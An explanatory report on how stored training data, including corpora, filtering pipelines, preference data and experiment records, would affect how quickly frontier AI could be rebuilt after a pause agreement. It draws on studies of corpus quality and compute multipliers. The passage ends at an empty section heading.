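# Stored training data and the rebuilding of frontier AI after a pause

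## What do AI developers keep after training, and why does it matter to a pause?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A developer makes one by feeding an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers are adjusted until it predicts the data well. Those numbers are the model's weights, and whoever has them can run the model. Besides the weights, the developer still has the text after training, along with the software that cleaned it, records of which answers people preferred, practice problems that software can mark, and a lot of text written by earlier models.

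The material developers keep after training matters to a proposed pause agreement, in which states would agree to halt or cap the development of more capable AI. Even if the parties deleted their most capable models, developers could still have nearly everything they had used to make them. The agreement's value would therefore depend partly on how quickly someone could rebuild those models.

### From raw text to a deployed model

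To build a training dataset, developers first use automated programs called crawlers to save copies of web pages. They add books, scientific papers, computer code, licensed archives, images and video. Much of this material is useless for training, including menus, advertisements, spam and often many copies of the same page.

A filtering pipeline turns this data into a pretraining corpus. Software strips out page code, sorts documents by language and removes duplicates. Small models called classifiers then score each document for quality or subject, which helps the developer decide what to keep. The developer must also decide how much code and mathematics to include and how often to repeat the best documents. Theory gives little guidance on these choices, so developers train many small models on different versions of the corpus and compare the results. These trials leave records of which settings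 worked and which failed.

Pretraining comes next, and usually takes a great deal of computing. The training program splits the corpus into tokens, units that average about four characters of English, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Researchers measure the computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for a standard network is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, so a model with 100 billion weights and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

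A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. Developers teach it to do both in further training called post-training. They show the model worked examples of good answers. They also gather preference data, in which a judge marks which of two or more answers is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind of answer. Other post-training uses reinforcement-learning tasks, each of which consists of a problem, a setting in which the model attempts it (such as a code repository) and a program or judge that scores the attempt. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), post-training began to grow more important and more expensive in late 2024 because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and pipelines for synthetic data, which is text that a model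 wrote or rewrote. Developers use synthetic data in pretraining too.

Finally, deployment produces data. The developer may log users' requests and which answers they accept or complain about, as far as its privacy terms allow. These logs show where the model fails on real work, so they are useful for the next round of post-training.

### What stays on disk

Frontier developers disclose little about what they retain, so the inventory below is inferred from what each stage uses and produces. A given company may hold less.

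| Holding | Stage | What a rebuilder without it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawls and other source material | Collection | Crawl the web again; buy or scan the rest again |
| Pipeline code and classifiers | Filtering | Rewrite the software and retrain the classifiers |
| Filtered pretraining corpus | Filtering | Run the pipeline over the raw material again |
| Records of data experiments | Filtering, pretraining | Repeat the small training runs, failures included |
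| Preference data | Post-training | Hire judges again, or use a model as the judge |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Post-training | Write the problems, settings and scoring programs again |
| Synthetic data | Pretraining, post-training | Find a model good enough to write it again |
| User logs | Deployment | Release a product and wait for people to use it |
| Weights and checkpoints | Pretraining, post-training | Train the model again |

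Developers can use several of the items in the table to rebuild others. They can recreate the corpus from a raw crawl if they still have a working pipeline. They can use the weights to generate synthetic data again, and a capable model can also stand in for human judges. Deleting the weights therefore removes both the model and a tool for remaking other items in the table.

Most of what developers keep takes up little space. Ten trillion tokens, at four characters each, come to about 40 terabytes of plain text, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. The 100 billion weights in the earlier example, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes. Raw crawls and video are much larger, but storing them still requires no AI chips.

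Training corpora and trained weights are also easy to copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes both as non-rival, an economist's term for goods that one party can use without leaving less for anyone else. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one data centre at a time, and an inspector can count it. An inspector who watches a developer erase a corpus can confirm that this copy is gone, but not whether others exist.

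### What a pause agreement restricts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a long international halt, has written a detailed draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Parties would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval.

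The draft backs these thresholds with controls on chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster at that limit would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train.

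Under the draft, a party that reports a training run must give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data used in it. But the articles on training, chips and research do not limit the datasets a developer may keep between runs.

Scher and colleagues also want people to be able to keep using today's models, so a pause that included deletion would go further than theirs. States might still consider deletion because, as Scher and colleagues argue, once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm just by running, controls on training no longer suffice and governments must control its use as well. Deletion would be the crudest way to do that, and the parties would be more likely to face the choice the later a pause came. Proposed pauses also differ in length, from five years in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan (2026) uses as a test case in *Agreements Have a Clock*, to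 potentially decades in the institute's draft.

If a pause limited only computing, better data could still allow some progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a cap on training compute as the working case and observes that even a cap below common practice would not pause AI development, because data quality and algorithms would continue to improve. Researchers describe these gains with a compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute one corpus or method needs than another to reach the same score. If a new corpus has a multiplier of three, a developer who stays at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the old corpus.

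Finke assumes this without measuring it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but that figure covers algorithmic progress as a whole, and they do not say how much of it came from data. This trend is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as computing. The objection therefore applies fully to an agreement that only caps computing, and less to one that also restricts research.

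Finke's main subject is how such an agreement would end. The treaties in the survey, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Paris Agreement, contain rules for a dissatisfied state to leave, but none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

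That notice period is based on hardware. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips and is starting to build facilities for them, and takes the figure of four months from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. The calculation leaves out the data each side has stored. That data might well matter, since Finke also warns that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to expire could spend the end of it preparing for a burst of development. A cap on training compute would still let developers collect and filter text throughout the pause, because that work is not a training run.

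### Reconstitution time

The quantity at stake is reconstitution time: the time from a decision to rebuild until a system matches the frontier at which development stopped. How much of it a data archive removes depends on what else the rebuilder lacks. In the simplest schedule, a developer prepares the data, which takes *D* months, while also assembling and powering the chips, which takes *H* months. Pretraining follows. If the run needs *C* FLOP and the cluster delivers *R* FLOP a month, and if post-training and testing take *P* months, then

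*T* = max(*D*, *H*) + *C*/*R* + *P*.

A stored corpus reduces *D*. If it is better than anything the rebuilder could otherwise assemble, it also reduces *C* by its compute multiplier. Preference data and reinforcement-learning tasks reduce *P*. But a smaller *D* saves no calendar time as long as the chips take longer to get than the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that the data would take six months to replace. If the rebuilder must first build a gigawatt-scale data centre, for which Finke gives twelve months as the fastest planned schedule, stored data would not let pretraining start any sooner, because the data could be replaced during construction. But if the chips are already in place because the agreement allowed them to keep running older models, pretraining could start six months earlier with stored data. Real projects overlap their stages more than this, and a team can write reinforcement-learning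 tasks while pretraining runs. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month saving would be nearly as large as that lead.

Even if every dataset were gone, rebuilding a frontier model should also take less time than developing it did, provided the people and the chips are still around. The original team did not know whether its approach would work, and it spent time and computing power on ideas that failed. A rebuilder knows that the target is reachable and roughly how people reached it, and can check progress against published scores. Over a long pause, however, people would forget things and change careers, which would slow a rebuild.

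Two related terms measure something else. Scher and colleagues use "breakout time" for the period between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success, which lies well beyond any frontier that a pause would freeze. They suggest that it might be a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, since a country would have to rebuild that infrastructure first. Gan's catch-up time is how long a trailing country needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Gan subtracts the delay in mounting a reply to get the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival secretly resumes. In Gan's model the leader still has its frontier system, whereas after a deletion neither side would have one and both would be racing to regain a level they had already reached.

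### Stored data in the verification literature

Work on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on the models, data and code that large-scale AI work creates or uses, but its framework is based on compute accounting. A verifier checks that all large-scale use of AI chips went to compliant activities, and so encounters data when chips process it, not while it sits on an idle drive. Even for data in use, a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data falls within the paper's scope, but a rule on all of it might not, because a developer could break that rule with a small amount of computing.

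Scher and Thiergart (2024) organise *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* around three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and ensuring that an evaluation tests the right model. None of these goals is a limit on stored datasets. Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, with separate headings for the security of model weights and of algorithmic secrets, but no heading for the security of datasets. One open question they list is how long an actor would need to reach a given level of AI capability from different starting points. Reconstitution time is a special case of that question.

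Others have argued that AI policy should pay more attention to data in general. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects to rules that single out the largest models, arguing that smaller ones can match them with large or high-quality datasets. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) called the use of data to govern frontier AI a "comparatively neglected question". A narrower question is how much stored training data would help developers rebuild after a pause. The evidence on this comes largely from machine-learning researchers who measured how much a better corpus or a new set of tasks improves a model. They were trying to train better models and did not measure how long a rebuild would take, so the number of months saved has to be inferred from their results.

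## How is a pretraining corpus made, and how much compute does it save?

Frontier developers rarely publish their filtering pipelines, so detailed accounts come from academic groups and from companies that release their data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually thorough account. The team built a corpus called DCLM-Baseline, tested alternatives at each step, and released the data, the code and a list of their experiments. Several later corpora build on their methods.

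Li and colleagues started with everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected from 2013 to 2022, about 200 billion documents. They left out later pages, partly to avoid text written by language models. The documents contained 240 trillion tokens, of which the finished corpus keeps 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%.

### The steps of a filtering pipeline

The first step is to extract readable text from the page code. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text, which many early corpora used. Li and colleagues compared it with the output of two other extraction programs by training the same model, with 1.4 billion weights, on each version. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. The model trained on Common Crawl's extracted text scored 20.7, and the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5. Li and colleagues chose the program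 that led to the 24.1 score because it ran eight times faster than the one that led to 24.5.

Next, most pipelines identify each page's language with a small classifier that recognises 157 languages. Simple rules then remove pages based on features that a program can count, such as length, repetition or an average line of more than 100 characters. These rules catch error messages, stock tickers and leftover page code. Li and colleagues took their rules from the earlier RefinedWeb corpus because models trained on it outscored models trained on three other public corpora. Two of those included Wikipedia and other well-regarded sources, while RefinedWeb consisted only of more carefully filtered web pages.

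The pipeline also removes duplicates. Li and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of every phrase already processed. The program splits each paragraph into runs of 13 tokens and checks whether each run is in the record. It deletes the paragraph if most of its runs are, and it applies the same test to whole documents. On a sample of 76 billion tokens, this removed 26% of the text and raised the score from 24.7 to 26.8.

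The size of a corpus is a poor measure of how much distinct text it holds. The crawl was split into ten pieces to save time, and the filter ran on each piece separately, so copies of the same page could survive in different pieces. The 3.8 trillion tokens therefore include repeats. In one test, splitting the crawl into 32 pieces would have left 3.9 trillion tokens at the end of the pipeline, while treating it as a single piece would have left 1.3 trillion, with similar scores.

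A trained quality classifier makes the last big cut. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of what they wanted: popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and a set of instructions with answers that came partly from OpenAI's models. They scored every remaining page with the classifier and kept the top 10%. If the kept and rejected pages were about the same length, the earlier steps must have left very roughly 40 trillion tokens.

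In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the classifier raised the score from 27.5 with no quality filter to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6, and keeping the pages that other pages linked to most gave 26.1, which was worse than not filtering for quality. The choice of examples used to train the classifier mattered even more. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, a classifier trained on the Reddit answers and instructions gave a score of 41.0, and one trained on Wikipedia gave 35.7. Human judgments of quality were also a poor guide to which pages made good training data.

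Developers then decide how much of each source to include. Li and colleagues tried replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and questions from technical forums. This raised the scores of models trained on C4, an older and less filtered web corpus, by 2.2 points, but lowered the scores of models trained on their own corpus by 1.2. They still added code and mathematics before training their largest model, because their general tests gave little weight to those subjects.

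Some developers now calculate the proportions. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) describes a method in which the model spends the first fifth of its training on equal shares of five sources. The researchers then train five small add-ons to the model, each on text mostly from one source, and blend the add-ons in 20 different proportions. They score each blend on unseen text, fit a formula that predicts the score from the proportions, and use the proportions with the best predicted score for the rest of the training. They tested the method on models with up to 530 million weights.

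All of these choices depend on test trainings, which are useful only if the data that works best for small models also works best for large ones. To check this, Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a dataset at several model sizes. Results from models with 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with results from models with 6.9 billion, and the correlation was 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. A trial at the smallest size takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, while a trial at 6.9 billion weights takes at least 3,700 hours.

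### Dolma 3 and Nemotron-CC

More recent corpora extend this sequence of steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its models and their training data. Dolma 3's pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. From this pool, the institute made a mix of 6 trillion tokens by repeating some documents and leaving others out. The 9 trillion tokens are not comparable to the 240 trillion in DCLM's pool, which was unfiltered.

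Dolma 3 differs from DCLM-Baseline in several ways. Ettinger and colleagues wrote new software that removes duplicates across trillions of tokens at once. They also converted a large collection of academic PDFs into plain text. About 22 million of these documents are longer than 8,000 tokens, which makes them useful for teaching a model to handle long documents. Together they hold 640 billion tokens. One new method sets the proportions of sources when tokens are limited, and another repeats better documents more often.

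Dolma 3 is a series of corpora used in three stages of training. The first stage uses the main mix. For the second, Ettinger and colleagues selected 100 billion tokens from a separate pool of 2 trillion, concentrating on code, mathematics and questions with answers. Small teams quickly tested individual sources for this stage, and the researchers then tested whole candidate mixes, including how well a model trained on each mix responded to post-training. The third stage uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. An archive that held only the main mix would lack the data for the second and third stages.

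Ettinger and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens of the main mix. By the usual rule of thumb, that took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the limit on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. A fully public corpus can therefore already supply enough data for a training run at that limit.

The chip company Nvidia has taken a different approach with its Nemotron corpora, using a language model to rephrase web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes version 2.1 of Nemotron-CC, which added over 2.5 trillion tokens to the previous version. Nvidia had previously rephrased only the pages with the highest quality scores. For version 2.1, it rephrased the next tier down, across 110 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2025, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia also processed three newer Common Crawl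 snapshots with the recipe from *Nemotron-CC* (2024).

Nvidia also translated pages from nine languages into English. After training began, its researchers found that the quality classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations.

### What curation costs

The training runs behind DCLM-Baseline used nearly as much chip time as training and evaluating a much larger model. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, and they estimate that all their training runs took about 1.2 million H100 hours. Their records cover 859,000 of those hours, 83% of which went to models of about 7 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100s to train and evaluate the first reasoning version of their 32-billion-weight model. That is about 1.4 million H100 hours, which cost $2.75 million at their price of $2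 an hour.

The 56 days also leave out most of the work on Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the figure mainly reflects applying a finished recipe, and that substantial changes or new research ideas could have made the project much longer. A rebuilder with the corpus and recipe would need roughly 56 days, but one without them would first have to repeat the research or find a substitute.

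A frontier developer would have little trouble supplying the computing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could deliver 1.2 million H100-hours in half a day, though the experiments would take longer because researchers need the results of one round to plan the next. Labour is harder to estimate. *DataComp-LM* has 59 authors and credits eight people with filtering and five with deduplication, some of whom did both. These figures also come from a project whose largest model had 7 billion weights, and frontier developers may spend much more on their trials.

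### What the finished corpus does not preserve

A finished corpus stores the result of all this work. At four characters a token, DCLM-Baseline is about 15 terabytes of plain text. A rebuilder could train on it without the classifier and without knowing why any page was included. If the developer stored the final mix, the archive would also preserve the proportions of the sources and the number of times each document appears.

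But the finished corpus lacks the pages the developer rejected, which matters if the next model needs more text or a different kind. Nvidia got its 2.1 trillion extra tokens from pages that had missed the top quality tier. A developer who had kept only that tier would have had to go back to the crawl for them. DCLM-Baseline is also small for some modern training runs. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as Li and colleagues' largest model, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly four times what DCLM-Baseline holds.

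The code and classifiers allow a developer to process new material. With them, a rebuilder could apply the old standards to pages that appeared during the pause, or keep the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10%. Someone who had only the corpus could probably recover part of this ability by training a new classifier to recognise pages that resemble it, but this would not recover the extraction settings or the rules for duplicates.

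The experiment records document failures that a rebuilder could not learn about from the finished corpus. Li and colleagues, for example, tested a deduplication rule that checked runs as short as five tokens. It seemed to help until they looked at scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. At 6.9 billion weights, a model trained with the five-token minimum scored 32.5% and one trained with a 13-token minimum scored 44.3%, though their general scores were within a point of each other. The shorter limit may have deleted short passages, such as lists and exam questions, that resembled one another. The records also document the link-based filter that made results worse and the translated advertisements that Nvidia's classifiers misjudged.

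A rebuilder who wanted to train the same kind of model again would get most of the benefit from the corpus alone. To go beyond that kind of model, they would also need the code and the records, which take up far less space than the corpus.

### The compute multiplier

If a model needs *C* FLOP to reach some score on an old corpus and *C′* FLOP to reach it on a new one, the compute multiplier of the new corpus is

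*M*(*C*) = *C* / *C′*.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio a compute-equivalent gain. The paper defines the gain as a function of *C* because an improvement can save a larger share of the compute in a large run than in a small one. The gain also depends on the test and on the older method chosen for comparison.

As an example, the table gives Li and colleagues' general score for models they trained on five corpora, with the same training recipe at each size.

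| Corpus | 0.4 billion weights, 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.4 billion, 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 billion, 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 billion, 5.7 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 30.5 | 37.1 |
| Dolma 1 | 13.6 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
| RedPajama | 15.4 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 15.1 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 39.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 18.0 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 |

The model of 2.8 billion weights scored 37.1 when trained on DCLM-Baseline. Matching that score with C4 took a model of 6.9 billion weights and six times as much compute, so DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over C4 is about six at that score. At a score of about 30, the multiplier is just under four. RefinedWeb's multiplier over C4, estimated by interpolation, is only about two at 2.8 billion weights. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' reading of the same study, which is that most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another.

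These figures are rough. Li and colleagues could not fully measure how much scores vary between runs, and another of their tables lists C4's score at the largest size as 34.2, nearly three points lower. They report that their best model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. But the two models differ in more than their data, so the comparison within the table is a fairer test of the corpus.

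No multiplier can be calculated for MMLU, because models trained on C4 scored about 25%, the same as random guessing, at every size in the table. The largest model trained on DCLM-Baseline reached about 40%. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on another open model from the Allen Institute, confirmed that mixing in DCLM-Baseline helped most on MMLU. It attributes this to Li and colleagues having built their corpus through a series of trials that targeted MMLU and similar tests.

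Li and colleagues checked whether their training data contained the exam questions. They removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and trained again, and the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. The corpus's gain on MMLU therefore probably comes from text that teaches what the exam covers. But part of any corpus's multiplier reflects how well its makers matched it to the test, and the multiplier could be smaller on tasks they did not consider.

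### Corpora against model recipes

A stored corpus would be less useful to a rebuilder if it worked well only with the training methods of its time. In a relevant experiment, reported in September 2026, two researchers chose a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which its makers filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

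The researchers then trained each recipe on each corpus, for a total of 49 combinations, at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also trained selected combinations at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. At each budget they varied the size of the model to find the best balance between weights and tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Because each corpus contains different text, the researchers could not compare how well the models predicted text. They used ten fairly easy tests instead, most of them multiple choice.

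At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7, or 1.24 a year. Newer corpora were not always better. The Pile, which has 22 sources including medical papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests were in ordinary English and most of what the Pile added did little to raise scores.

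The researchers also asked whether the two kinds of improvement depended on each other. They modeled each of the 49 scores as an average plus an amount for the recipe and an amount for the corpus. This explained 88% of the variation in the scores. The rest came from interactions between recipe and corpus and from noise in the tests.

This means a better corpus should raise the score by a similar amount whatever recipe a rebuilder uses. Someone who had lost the original training code could use a published recipe and still get much of the benefit of the stored data. Likewise, someone who had lost the corpus would keep most of the benefit of a good recipe.

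However, the compute savings from the recipe and the corpus do not simply multiply. The researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over the six years from 2019 to 2025. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44 times. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model. Together, the changes gave a gain of 7.9 times over an older type of network, but multiplying their individual gains predicted 21.7 times.

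A rebuilder today would start with a modern recipe, so the joint figure is more useful. If the recipe alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the recipe and corpus together cut it by a factor of 15, then replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 corpus would cut it by a factor of about four. This calculation assumes that the researchers measured the gain from recipes on the 2019 corpus, and both inputs are uncertain. But it suggests that twelvefold is too high an estimate for someone who already has good training methods.

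### Would the savings hold for a frontier model?

The largest budget in the 2026 experiment was 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the draft agreement's cap. The researchers doubt the result would carry over to much larger models. A small model has little capacity and wastes some of it on poor text, while a large one might absorb nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat the same documents dozens of times. The researchers note that this tends to work worse than using more text of lower average quality.

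In Li and colleagues' table, the benefit of filtering did not shrink as size increased, which is some evidence against the first worry. DCLM-Baseline led C4 by 4.9 points at the smallest size and by 7.7 points at the largest, where the budget was 570 times the maximum in the 2026 experiment.

The worry about running out of text is more serious. Li and colleagues gave each model in the table about 20 tokens per weight, so even the largest used only 138 billion tokens and had plenty of good text to draw on. Frontier developers train on far more text for a given size of model, up to 100 times as much by the 2026 researchers' estimate, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. No public experiment in this group compares corpora under those conditions. A developer planning such a run would value a corpus that is large as well as good.

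Model recipes might also matter more at scale than the 2026 experiment suggests. Many changes since 2019 keep large training runs from breaking down or let them use thousands of chips at once, and a small test shows little of their benefit. On the other hand, the experiment excluded synthetic data and text from experts, which may make it understate the value of data. In Nemotron-CC-v2.1, rewritten text, a form of synthetic data, made up most of the new tokens.

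Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to network design and training, mostly one at a time, and found that changes since 2017 saved a modest amount of compute in small models. Extrapolating from those tests, they attributed most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute as models grow. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

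Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, so their results don't contradict the claim that data mattered most. They trained every model on C4 and took a rough estimate of the savings from data, up to threefold, from other studies. They left that estimate out of their main totals because it was so uncertain. They also started from an older type of network, while the 2026 experiment started with a Transformer. Both studies found that changes to the recipe since the Transformer have saved fairly little compute in small models.

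The large extrapolated figures are less certain. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million weights, and their revised paper extrapolates to a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Changing one fitted quantity by a quarter can lower that estimate to 485 or raise it to 35,860.

A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers both explanations and gives its author's own views. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimates vary widely partly because developers often do not reveal how much computing they used, and partly because many estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any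 given time.

The post suggests that better data explains much of this progress. It cites an experienced practitioner who notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and who attributes nearly all of the difference to training data. The practitioner also argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would be much worse than GPT-4, but that people credit the improvement to size because nobody has released such a model. This was a judgment from experience, and the practitioner proposed testing it by training both old and new designs on both old and new data, which the 2026 experiment did on a small scale.

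The Epoch article also cites spending on data. The data company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But much of that money buys expert answers and reinforcement-learning tasks, so it is weak evidence of the value of a filtered web corpus. Data may also not explain everything, according to the article, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on the output of other models and still found very fast progress.

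The historical dispute matters less for a pause than it first appears, because everyone in the field knows about the Transformer and about how to balance model size against the amount of training text, and deleting files would not change that. A developer could lose a corpus, however. How much that would set the developer back depends on the best replacement, which today would be a recent public corpus and not one from 2019. If data continued to improve by a factor of 1.51 a year, a private corpus two years ahead of the public ones would have a compute multiplier of about 2.3 over them. Frontier developers do not publish the comparisons that would show how far ahead they are.

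## Could a deleted corpus be collected again?

Most of a pretraining corpus is text that other people wrote and published, so a developer who deletes the corpus loses one copy. The originals stay on websites, in libraries and in public archives. Whether and how quickly a rebuilder could collect the material again depends on where each part came from.

### Public web text

Web text is the easiest part to replace, because Common Crawl publishes a new sample of the web about once a month, free to download. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawlers saved 2.14 billion pages in two weeks that month. The compressed files take up about 93 terabytes, which would take 21 hours to download at 10 gigabits a second. Nvidia used 110 of these snapshots for one version of Nemotron-CC. If they were all as large as the August one, downloading them would take about three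 months at the same speed, or about ten days on a connection ten times as fast.

Researchers have already rebuilt old corpora from this archive. To study how training data ages, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used Common Crawl to make versions of C4 for 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*). For each version, they removed every page that Common Crawl had saved after the cutoff year.

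Someone rebuilding a corpus could skip much of the filtering by starting with a finished public one, such as DCLM-Baseline or Dolma 3. Common Crawl's data also now includes IBM's labels for page quality and subject, which would help a developer who had lost their own classifiers.

The rebuilder would not need to collect the same pages again. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, and notes that leading models at the time seemed to use about 15 trillion, or a twentieth of that. Replacement is harder than this comparison implies, because Li and colleagues discarded more than 98% of the tokens they started with.

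Common Crawl is also an incomplete substitute for a large developer's own crawl. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry and found 7,787 working sites. About three quarters of them were missing from Common Crawl's archives for July to September 2026. A developer that runs its own crawlers may therefore hold many pages that no public archive has. Many of these pages probably come from small sites, and it is unclear how much useful text they would add.

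The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has a much larger collection. Its Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion saved pages, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*. But Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports that the archive limits bulk downloads and that its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. A government might get access even if a company could not.

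### Books, business records and user data

Books would take longer to replace. Libraries and publishers still have copies, but a developer who had scanned books would have to obtain and scan them again. A developer who had licensed digital files would have to ask the publisher for them again, perhaps under a new contract. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) lists several licensing deals, including ones with the academic publisher Wiley and the discussion site Reddit.

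Kandpal and Raffel also point to public collections of out-of-copyright and freely licensed text, which hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words. They cover different subjects from ordinary web text and leave out most modern books. The Internet Archive once scanned and lent library books, but four publishers successfully sued to stop it.

Private business records may have no other copy. Spirit Airlines, an American discount carrier, shut down in May 2026, and Google won an auction for its internal records in August. A bankruptcy judge approved the $10 million sale on 17 November (CNA, *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*). The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams workplace chat messages (Smalley 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Google plans to use them for product development and AI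 training.

Crawlers could never have collected Spirit Airlines' internal records, because the airline kept them private. Nobody can produce them again, because the airline no longer exists. The records are useful for training partly because they show how pieces of work fit together. According to HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI*, a contractor will remove people's names but keep the links between emails, IT tickets and code changes. If Google later deleted its copy, it could recover the data only if the bankruptcy estate still had the originals, and someone would have to remove the personal details again.

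A rebuilder might not need Spirit's records in particular. Other companies will fail, and some that are still operating might sell their records. Besides Google, the AI company Mercor also wanted the Spirit data, and bid $7.5 million for it. The bids do not show how much such data improves a model.

A developer that kept older models online during a pause could replace deleted user data more easily than one that had shut down its service, because it would receive new requests every day. The public web is a poor substitute for user logs. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared the web sources of training data with real conversations between people and chatbots, and found that much of the web text did not match what people used the chatbots for.

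### Closed sites and vanished pages

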